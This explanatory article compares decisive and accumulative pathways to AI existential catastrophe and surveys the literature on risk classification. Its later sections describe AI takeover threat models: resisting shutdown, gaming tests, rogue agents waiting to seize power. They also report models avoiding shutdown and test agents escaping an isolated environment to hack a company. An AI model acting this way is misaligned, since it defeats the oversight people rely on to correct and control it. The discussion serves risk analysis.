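# Decisive and accumulative pathways to AI existential catastrophe

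## The two pathways and the terms needed to compare them

Decisive and accumulative pathways are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On the decisive pathway, a very powerful AI causes one abrupt, large-scale event from which humanity never recovers. On the accumulative pathway, AI causes many smaller disruptions that add up and worsen one another until weakened societies collapse permanently. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named both pathways in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

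Earlier writing on AI existential catastrophe focused mostly on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Researchers tended to treat the social risks of AI, such as manipulation, surveillance, job loss and discrimination, separately, as harms that a civilization would survive. Kasirzadeh argues that a civilization might not survive them if enough of them build up and interact. Judging that argument requires clear definitions, because writers use "existential", "catastrophe" and "decisive" in more than one sense.

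### Outcomes and the routes to them

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster, or at least cope with it, while a "terminal" one kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counts even a conventional world war as endurable, along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

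In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition: an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk that threatens this destruction. He also counts near-complete destruction, such as a collapse of civilization that leaves only a remote chance of recovery, and deliberately leaves the cutoff vague.

In a forum post comparing these definitions, the research group Convergence Analysis warns that people often say "existential risk" when they mean the catastrophe itself rather than the possibility of it. Confusing the two can make an estimate ambiguous. For example, one paper on pandemics arising from research gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". That could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand ends humanity, or that one in ten thousand carries some chance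 of doing so.

Neither Bostrom's nor Ord's definition of existential catastrophe requires it to be sudden. Bostrom's list of existential disasters runs from sudden "bangs" to gradual "whimpers". Ord dates a slow catastrophe by its point of no return, so a climate catastrophe would happen when people could no longer avert the disaster, even if the worst suffering came much later. He also counts a world that irrevocably gives up further technology, though nothing would look like a disaster at the time. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists further cases without extinction, including a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization.

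So the outcome is one thing and the route to it another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a formula that keeps them apart. Let C be some acute catastrophe and E the existential outcome. In slightly simplified notation,

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The product covers disasters that humanity fails to recover from. The last term covers existential outcomes reached without such a disaster, such as a slow and permanent loss of human control over events. C can be enormous without leading to E. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, as an example of a catastrophe that allows eventual recovery.

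Causing a catastrophe is also different from being one. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which leads, through a chain of unforeseeable consequences, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. It would be odd to call the help a catastrophe. But she doubts that we can distinguish the two by how much harm an event contains in itself, because most of the loss in any existential catastrophe lies in the long future that follows. The same difficulty applies to the accumulative pathway, where a rigged election or a wave of layoffs may contribute to an existential catastrophe without being one.

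### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh posted her paper as a preprint on 15 January 2024 and revised it in February 2024 and January 2025. *Philosophical Studies* published the final version on 30 March 2025.

Her decisive hypothesis is that existential risks from superintelligence "concern the possibility of abrupt large-scale events" that end in extinction or an unrecoverable decline of humanity's potential. She draws it from Bostrom's writing and from Ord's description of a catastrophe as a single decisive event. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI existential risks "accumulate through a series of lower-severity disruptions" over a long period. Together, these disruptions wear away the whole system's resilience "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse".

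Resilience is how large a shock a system can absorb and still return to its former state. A threshold is the point past which a small further change moves a system into a different, lasting state. A trigger, which Kasirzadeh also calls a stressor event, is the event that starts the final collapse of a weakened system. A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes the next in connected systems, as when a power station fails and overloads its neighbors.

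The hypotheses differ in the kinds of AI they cover. The decisive hypothesis concerns superintelligence, although Kasirzadeh adds that it would hold equally for a narrower AI with extremely dangerous and uncontrollable capabilities. The accumulative hypothesis covers AI at any level of capability. The risks that accumulate are the social risks, which she sorts into six groups: unaccountable systems, unfair or biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and threats to political, economic and environmental stability.

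She then uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another, to draw three contrasts between the pathways.

One difference between the pathways is that on the decisive pathway the disturbance comes from a single superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests, while on the accumulative pathway it comes from many different AI systems that each do limited, local damage.

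The two pathways also differ in how harm spreads. A superintelligence seeking resources could spread through computing, finance, manufacturing and energy, and Kasirzadeh assumes it could reach every significant part of society. Ordinary AI systems act on particular clusters of institutions and people. For example, trading algorithms disturb markets and recommender systems distort public debate. The damage spreads to other clusters only through the links between them.

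The pathways also develop differently over time. Each resource that a superintelligence gains makes it better at gaining the next and leaves people less able to intervene, so the decline is fast and one-way. Accumulating harms allow partial recovery. Kasirzadeh draws their course as a zigzag, with local improvements even as fragility rises overall. In her account, the danger comes from a loss of self-correction, because as damage builds up, each new disruption becomes more likely to reinforce the existing instability than to resolve it.

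### Four questions inside one distinction

Kasirzadeh describes each pathway as a combination of features, but those features need not occur together. The speed of the damage is separate from the number of causes, and neither determines whether an AI intends the result or whether a single event decides the outcome.

Four examples help to separate these questions. Kasirzadeh retells Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips gets rid of humans, because they might switch it off and their atoms would make more paperclips. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a biological attack in which a person uses an AI tool to design a pathogen and then releases it. In Kasirzadeh's own scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack on power grids strikes a world that AI harms have already weakened. The last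 example is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes and criticizes it alongside Kasirzadeh's account. The table assumes in every case that humanity never recovers.

| Example | How fast? | How many causes? | Does an AI intend the result? | Does one event settle it? |
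|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Fast | One AI | Yes, as a means to its goal | Yes |
| Pathogen that a person designs with AI and releases | Fast | One attack | No, a person does | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario | Slow build-up, fast collapse | Many | No AI aims at collapse | Only because of earlier damage |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slow | Many | No | No |

Only the paperclip maximizer and the 2040 scenario fit Kasirzadeh's wording. The pathogen is as abrupt as a decisive catastrophe, but it requires no superintelligence, and the user controls the AI tool throughout. Gradual disempowerment lacks the stressor event and may also lack the collapse. In Jedlička's summary, it ends with AI running the state effectively and citizens no longer having a say, whereas the 2040 scenario ends in continent-wide blackouts and war.

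Some writers nevertheless group the two slow cases together. Jedlička treats both as gradual scenarios. Chin, citing Kasirzadeh, defines "gradual loss of control" as an erosion that lasts until a critical event triggers catastrophe. But in Chin's worked example, AI displaces human labor until people cannot afford to live, with no sudden event along the way. The probability formula would group the cases in the table differently. The 2040 scenario passes through an acute catastrophe, however slow the build-up, so it belongs in the product with the paperclip maximizer and the pathogen. Only gradual disempowerment falls under the last term.

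Speed and number of causes are separate questions, although in the table the fast cases have one cause and the slow cases have many. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a small counterexample. One very large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion in market value vanished in that time. Chin cites the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because the collapse took minutes but the move to automated trading took years. "Fast" can therefore describe the build-up or the collapse, and it is unclear unless the writer specifies which. Grey and Segerie divide systemic risks, which require no single AI to behave badly, into decisive and accumulative ones, so "decisive" in their usage cannot mean "caused by one AI".

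A slow harm can also have simple causes. Chin classes the climate damage from energy-intensive data centers as linear, meaning that it follows a direct chain from cause to effect, even though the damage builds up continuously and no single event triggers it.

An AI could cause a sudden catastrophe without intending harm, since it only has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in disaster. The paperclip maximizer, the standard example, is not hostile to people. Kasirzadeh allows that a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe deliberately or by accident, and Chin marks intent as "variable" for a sudden loss of control.

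### A general claim and a more modest one

Kasirzadeh clearly means to defend only the claim that some AI existential risks accumulate. She writes in her introduction that these risks do not *exclusively* take the form of huge events set off by superintelligence, and she later calls the two pathways complementary. Taken literally, however, the accumulative hypothesis is that AI existential risks in general accumulate, which a single credible route to a sudden AI takeover would refute. Her 2040 scenario could support at most the weaker claim, since one story, however detailed, can at best show that a route is possible.

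Other writers have read her paper in the modest sense. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses it to distinguish two types of risk, and as a reason to consider more mechanisms than the usual ones. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats single events and long trajectories as compatible ways of examining risk. A trajectory can include recognizable incidents, and accumulated effects can contribute to a later catastrophe.

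The modest claim is that some AI existential risk is accumulative. It needs far less evidence than the general claim, and less follows from it. A government that accepts only that such risk is possible still doesn't know how much attention to give it. Kasirzadeh goes further in her conclusion, saying she sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive view. Perhaps she only means that nobody should rule it out in advance, which seems right. If she means that the two are about equally likely, she would need probabilities, which her systems analysis doesn't provide. She herself calls for computer simulations to substantiate the hypothesis.

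She also briefly mentions a weaker version, accumulative AI *catastrophic* risk, which drops the requirement that the damage be permanent. The threshold for catastrophe is largely a matter of convention. Grey and Segerie set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, whereas Chin requires only several million deaths. On either convention, the weaker version is much easier to believe, because civilizations have collapsed before. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that none of those collapses caused extinction or was permanent. If that objection succeeds, it defeats only the existential version.

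## Earlier classifications of existential catastrophe by speed and cause

Researchers had described slow routes to existential catastrophe long before Kasirzadeh's preprint. Sundaram and Mani (2025) review earlier classifications in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, written for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council. They distinguish classifications that sort catastrophes by the state in which humanity ends up from those that sort by cause or by the process that leads there. The accumulative pathway describes a process, so it fits awkwardly into schemes that sort by outcome.

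### Classes of outcome

The best-known classification by outcome is Bostrom's from 2002. It relies on the idea of posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now. Bostrom thinks a large part of humanity's potential lies in becoming such a society, and he defines three of his four classes by whether humanity does so and what happens next.

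In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. For example, a disaster might destroy modern technology, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach.

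In a shriek, humanity reaches posthumanity but achieves only an extremely small part of what was possible and desirable. This could happen if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, so that the whole future reflected the group's peculiar values.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or almost vanished. Bostrom's main example is evolution among digital minds, which could copy themselves almost instantly and so would evolve far faster than humans do. Minds that spent some of their resources on "hobbies", his term for worthwhile but unproductive activities, would become less common relative to minds that spent everything on competing. Without nearly perfect protection of property, the hobbyists might die out. A society could tax the competitors to protect the hobbyists,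 but a society that did not would outcompete it. Bostrom concludes that the only way to avoid this outcome may be a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Bostrom warns that near-term choices may determine whether a whimper happens, even though it might take a very long time, because nobody may be able to halt the competition once it starts. The same could be true of other slow catastrophes, so the speed of the damage is a poor guide to how much time people have to prevent it.

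Bostrom's whimpers happen to posthuman civilizations, so the term does not cover Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, which is gradual but ends in the collapse of societies much like today's. That collapse is a crunch if people survive but never rebuild, and presumably a bang if nobody survives, since the final collapse would be fairly sudden even after decades of decline. An extinction that stayed slow to the end would fit none of Bostrom's four definitions. He mentions possible examples, such as a gradual loss of human fertility, but leaves them off his list of bangs because they seem too unlikely, and does not say whether they would also be too slow.

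If the accumulative pathway ends in a crunch, Bostrom's opinion of crunches is only weak evidence against it. He judges them much less probable than bangs and says they shouldn't dominate anyone's thinking, unless technological and economic development slows substantially. But this judgment is subjective, and it covers the causes he had in mind in 2002: exhausted resources, a stifling world government or some other static society, genetic selection against intelligence, and insurmountable technical obstacles. Interacting AI harms would have to come under his catch-all, "something unforeseen".

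The four classes also do not sort catastrophes by cause. A badly programmed superintelligence is classed as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the scheme with classes that refer to technological maturity instead of posthumanity. A civilization is technologically mature, roughly, when it has come close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

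| Class in 2002 | Speed in its definition | Closest class in 2013 | What happens in the 2013 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Relatively sudden | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity |
| Crunch | Not specified | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | Not specified | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right |
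| Whimper | Gradual | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good |

The match is loose, especially in the last row. A war that destroyed a mature civilization overnight would be subsequent ruination, but it would be nothing like a whimper. The later definitions no longer refer to speed and depend instead on whether the disaster comes before or after maturity. Slow extinction now has an obvious place, as does a collapse from which survivors never recover, which Bostrom lists as one form of permanent stagnation.

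The 2013 scheme does not distinguish between Kasirzadeh's two pathways. A superintelligence that wrecked civilization in a week and an accumulation of AI harms that wrecked it over thirty years would belong to the same class if both left survivors who never rebuilt. This is reasonable for describing how much humanity has lost, but less helpful for preventing the loss, so Sundaram and Mani prefer schemes based on cause and process.

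Some related definitions also still include suddenness. Sundaram and Mani quote a widely accepted 2017 definition of global catastrophic biological risks that includes the phrase "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". They consider it biased towards sudden events, and mention research at their own institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, on whether chronic diseases that spread from person to person might qualify as such risks.

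### Weaknesses as well as shocks

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid. Their complaint is that researchers had looked mostly for single events that could bring those outcomes about directly. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

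A hazard is an outside source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness it can act on, and exposure is the contact between the two. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an earthquake is the hazard, buildings that can't withstand it are the vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. Liu and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, so the multiplication signs mean only that the harm depends on all three factors together. A moderate earthquake under a badly built city can kill thousands of people, even though a violent one in an empty desert kills nobody.

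Some hazards would kill everyone however well societies were organized, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable. Liu and colleagues agree that in such cases the only useful response is to address the hazard itself. In other cases, they argue, the vulnerability or exposure can be the "existential" part, and the hazard can be ordinary. They cite the historian Niall Ferguson's image of a sandcastle that looks stable until one more grain brings it down. A hazard must still set off the collapse, but it may be a collection of small events that nobody notices.

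That is very close to the accumulative hypothesis, in which a stressor event hits a weakened system. It also helps show that AI has more than one role in Kasirzadeh's account. An AI-assisted cyberattack is a hazard, public distrust deepened by AI-generated propaganda is a vulnerability, and a power grid that depends on networked software is exposed to the attack. The decisive pathway depends almost entirely on the hazard, since a superintelligence able to defeat any defense would not need society to be fragile already.

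Liu and colleagues then divide vulnerabilities into four types, according to how people come to have them:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human. People need a steady supply of food, water and air, so a long volcanic winter threatens them more than it threatens some hardier species.
- Passive vulnerabilities exist because nobody has acted, as with the lack of a defense against asteroids.
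- Active vulnerabilities are side effects of things people do. Farmers around the world plant the same few staple crops, which makes the food supply more efficient and also easier for one disease to destroy.
- Intended vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone keeps on purpose. An intelligence service may know of a flaw in the software that runs critical infrastructure and leave it open, hoping to use it against a rival.

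Passive, active and intended vulnerabilities correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, and law and policy can address each more easily than the one before. Passive and active vulnerabilities each come in built, institutional and cultural forms. Most of AI's social risks would be active vulnerabilities. For example, a company that deploys a recommender system wants people to keep watching, and any damage to public debate is a by-product. A state that uses AI to spread distrust among its citizens so that they cannot organize against it would be maintaining an intended vulnerability.

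The sorting is not always convincing. Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, as an intended vulnerability, even though the usual worry is that developers would create it by mistake. They also include AI in their separate list of exposures, and they admit that the line between active and passive is thin. The types are probably most useful for asking who could remove a given weakness and why they haven't.

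Liu and colleagues anticipate the accumulative hypothesis more directly in one passage of the paper. They list four trends that AI might bring about without causing a catastrophe: geopolitical disruption, unemployment through automation, widespread automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda. They suggest that these trends could reinforce one another and leave the public deeply anxious about technology or distrustful of regulation. Governments might then pass rushed laws that make matters worse. International cooperation might decline until states could no longer deal with existential risks from AI, synthetic biology or climate change.

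The idea that ordinary AI harms could add up to an existential problem was in print about six years before Kasirzadeh's preprint. In this passage, AI weakens the capacity to respond to some other existential risk, which then does the damage, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account the accumulated harms themselves bring down civilization once a stressor arrives. Liu and colleagues' discussion of sandcastles and collapse could support that stronger claim, but they never apply it to AI in any detail.

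Liu and colleagues use "boring" for the slow and complicated decline that historians find when they study past civilizations, whereas Bostrom uses it for sudden extinction. Bostrom suspects that people judge the future partly by films and novels, which favor dramatic plots. Humanity suddenly dying out, with no warning and no heroes, would make a dull film, so people may wrongly dismiss this "boring scenario" as far-fetched. Both Bostrom and Liu and colleagues argue that readers should give more weight to scenarios that make poor stories. A bias towards good stories is a reason to doubt scenarios in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it doesn't show whether sudden extinction or gradual collapse is more likely.

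Liu and colleagues say that indirect and slower paths are potentially more likely than spectacular ones, but they give no estimates, and the historical collapses they rely on were limited in extent. They respond that formerly separate civilizations have now merged, so a collapse might no longer stay in one region.

Later researchers have taken up this way of thinking. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2018 scheme by Shahar Avin and colleagues that classifies a global catastrophe by the critical system it disrupts, the way it spreads worldwide, and the failure to prevent or limit it. For an asteroid strike, these would be the food supply, a dust cloud that blocks sunlight, and the lack of any technology to stop the impact. A 2025 framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues adds latent risk, which is created by present-day activity but becomes active only under certain future conditions, such as after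 a global catastrophe. Heavy dependence on AI might be an example if it caused no trouble until the data centers lost power and few people remembered how to do the work without AI.

### Raising the chance of other catastrophes

The social risks of AI could also be classified as existential risk factors, a concept from Ord. The EA Forum's entry *existential risk factor*, which follows Ord's book, defines a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as anything that decreases it. War between great powers is the standard example of a risk factor. Such a war might not be an existential catastrophe itself, but it could make several more likely by encouraging states to build and use dangerous weapons.

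One can measure a factor's contribution to existential risk by subtracting the risk that would remain without it from the total. The result is in percentage points, so it can be compared with the probability of an asteroid strike, for example. Ord thinks that great-power war may contribute at least as much existential risk as all natural hazards combined, which contribute very little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he points out that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the probability of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. He concludes that the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. A social condition that added one percentage point to the total would therefore matter at least twenty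 times as much as all natural hazards combined.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applied the concept to AI that already existed or would exist soon. Its framing is more cautious than Kasirzadeh's. If AI-generated misinformation made a nuclear war more likely, the misinformation would be a risk factor even if the war did all the destruction. In the formula from the previous section, AI would only have to raise P(C), the chance of an acute catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also requires P(E given C), the chance that humanity never recovers, to be substantial once AI has done its damage. Anyone who accepts the accumulative hypothesis should therefore accept that the social risks of AI are existential risk factors, but not the other way round.

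Measuring factors one at a time also works badly when harms interact. Suppose that misinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks together add one percentage point to existential risk, and that civilization would survive any two of them. Removing any one would then remove the whole percentage point, so each would appear to contribute a full point. The three contributions would add up to three points, although AI had added only one.

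### One slow AI failure and one sudden one

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow and a sudden catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). He wanted to replace what he considered a stereotype, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. In both of his scenarios, AI is widely used and nobody has found a reliable way to make it try to do what people want.

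In Christiano's slow scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, for example, so an automated police system that aimed to reduce reports might hide its failures and suppress complaints. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair, so they hand the repairs over to AI as well, again with a measurable target. People do get richer for a time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A state that tries to slow this process falls behind economically and militarily.

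The sudden story, "going out with a bang", begins with AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training might produce them because behaving well in training is also a good way to gain influence, though Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Such systems would be useful and look harmless for as long as people could still remove them. As more of society came to run on AI, it would eventually be unable to recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might cause a few AI systems to fail. The disruption would put other systems in situations unlike anything in their training, and they would fail too.

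Christiano uses Bostrom's terms, but not in exactly the same way. Christiano's whimper begins in a human society rather than a posthuman one, though it ends with a civilization that is spreading through the stars and in which today's values are only one weak influence among many. Under Bostrom's definitions, this could be a whimper or a shriek, depending on when society becomes posthuman and how much of value is left by then.

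Christiano's sudden failure fits the accumulative pathway better than his slow failure does. Like Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, it involves many separate systems, a society that has become fragile over a long period, and an outside shock that starts a cascade. He expects this catastrophe to come during a time of "heightened vulnerability". The slow failure has no stressor event and no collapse, so it has more in common with gradual disempowerment. Christiano also expects the two problems to interact in practice, and he sees no clean line between an AI that pursues a bad measure of what people want and one that has stopped pursuing it altogether.

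The accounts differ most over why humanity could not recover. In Christiano's sudden failure, the influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and are too sophisticated for people to remove. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave a similar reason why gradual change would be permanent. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, they have no alternative to relying on them, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the arrangement. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does not involve AI systems that resist recovery. The systems that do the damage may be simple, have no goals, and stop working when the power goes out, so whatever prevents recovery has to lie in the condition of the societies they leave behind.

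## How the decisive pathway works

On the decisive pathway, the AI itself prevents recovery. It becomes far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. It seeks resources and protection from shutdown because both help it reach those goals. It then takes control of the systems people depend on and defeats every attempt to take them back. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts such an AI, which would actively resist efforts to stop it, with nuclear contamination, which is only hard to clean up.

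### Harmless goals and dangerous means

The argument usually starts from two theses that Bostrom developed. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal, including a trivial one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AIs with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

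The paperclip maximizer, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, illustrates both theses. By the orthogonality thesis, its intelligence gives it no reason to think the goal is pointless. By the instrumental convergence thesis, it resists being switched off and gathers metal, energy and factories, and it treats human bodies as another source of atoms. Because no number of paperclips is enough, the future that best meets its goal is full of paperclips and has no people.

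Kasirzadeh retells a similar example, which she traces to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. An AI given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, takes over Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. This AI and the paperclip AI have unrelated goals, but both need energy and materials, and neither can finish if someone turns it off.

The paperclip maximizer resists shutdown only because shutdown means fewer paperclips, not because it values its own survival. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless people program one in, but the paperclip maximizer doesn't need such a drive. There is also some evidence that resistance to shutdown can appear without anyone intending it. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported tests in which models sometimes broke laws and disobeyed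 direct commands to avoid shutdown or replacement.

Neither thesis shows that a real AI would have a dangerous goal. The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, and an AI that wanted a hundred paperclips would have much less reason to take over the world than one that wanted as many as possible. So the argument also needs a reason to expect developers to get the goals wrong.

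Carlsmith gives several reasons why developers may fail to make an AI safe. It is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely, and developers can train an AI to perform a task long before they understand how it does so. Testing may not make up for this, because an AI that recognizes a test has an incentive to behave well until the test is over. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms reproduced by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and deleting the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. When Ofria randomized the test conditions, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed. The organisms had no plans or understanding, so selection alone was enough to make the test misleading.

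### One source that reaches everything

In Kasirzadeh's systems analysis, the harm comes from one source, a superintelligence that can reach every important subsystem. She argues that even human resistance spreads the disruption into social and political networks.

Her account also leaves out any counterbalancing feedback, a process that pushes back more strongly against a change as the change proceeds. When predators multiply, for example, they run short of prey and their numbers fall again. The paperclip story has no such feedback, so each gain in resources only makes the next one easier.

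Kasirzadeh presents these as assumptions. An obvious candidate for the missing check is AI's dependence on people, which Gyges (2026) describes in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*. Today's AI needs people to provide electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock, so people can unplug it. An AI that killed its maintenance workers would be like a predator that had eaten all its prey. Gyges agrees that an AI able to get its own power, parts and guarded buildings would be a reason to worry, but says that nothing close to it exists.

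That is a good objection to a takeover by today's models, but it is weaker against a superintelligence, which could presumably foresee the problem and wait until robots, or people who depended on it, would keep the power on. People also have to notice a problem before they can shut an AI down. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI realized only afterwards that its agents were responsible. Gyges blames poor supervision, and says there have been no big incidents since companies began watching more closely.

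### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument into premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI that can do three things: outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
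|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Building it so that it would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion in total damage | 65% |
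| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021. Even the philosopher Gus Skorburg, who doubts that AI will take over, writes in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) that it is rapidly becoming superhuman in fields such as mathematics and coding. If both premises were certain and the other estimates stayed the same, the overall probability would be about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt would then concern the two premises at 40%: that safe goals are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that people permanently lose control.

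The argument depends most on the premise that loss of control would be permanent. If AI often had bad goals but people could always correct it, the result would be a series of accidents, some of them terrible. But a single failure may be enough for an existential catastrophe if an AI can take control faster than people can take it back. This premise also has the least direct evidence. Researchers can look for bad goals in existing models, but no AI has ever held out against a whole society trying to stop it. Some versions of the argument obscure this difficulty by building permanence into a definition. If "superintelligence" means AI that can defeat any human defense, permanence follows, and the open question is whether anyone will build such an AI.

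Carlsmith's premises allow many separate systems to disempower humanity between them, at any speed, so his figure is not an estimate for Kasirzadeh's narrower decisive hypothesis.

Others are much more pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Joe Benton is less categorical in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He writes that agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years, that nobody may be able to constrain them, and that humanity may not survive. His main reason for urgency is that companies are racing to build AI that improves itself, which could make progress uncontrollable. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next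 ten years above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). These people know the technology well, but their estimates are personal judgments about something that has never happened.

### Long preparation for a sudden event

A decisive catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on extremely rapid progress, and he doesn't think the argument depends on it.

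In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) quotes a gradual version of the decisive pathway from Ajeya Cotra. Companies hand more and more work to AI agents, until a group of rogue agents controls an AI company and the development of its later models. By then governments and militaries may fully depend on those models, and the agents could seize power by force. The earlier steps could take years and look like ordinary business, while the models improved steadily. The agents would have a reason to wait, because an early attempt would fail and expose them, so their behavior would change suddenly. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to make fewer revealing mistakes as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, though he adds that people may also get better at catching them.

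In Christiano's sudden failure, an outside shock triggers the collapse of a society that relies on AI, whereas in Cotra's scenario the AI agents choose when it happens. Both begin with people gradually handing over work to AI, so the lead-up to a decisive catastrophe could look much like the early stages of an accumulative one.

Steckler takes the recent incidents seriously but doubts that they are early signs of AI overthrowing governments. He thinks seizing military power is much harder than takeover stories suggest, and he would rather policymakers dealt with poorly controlled AI in military settings, which could do large-scale harm without seizing power. His doubts concern the premise that Carlsmith's argument relies on most, which is that AI agents would succeed in using the opportunity that dependence on AI gives them.

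### Why the present risk looks low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophe from misalignment in its current models is unlikely. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do a lot without anyone noticing. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had nevertheless raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

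METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

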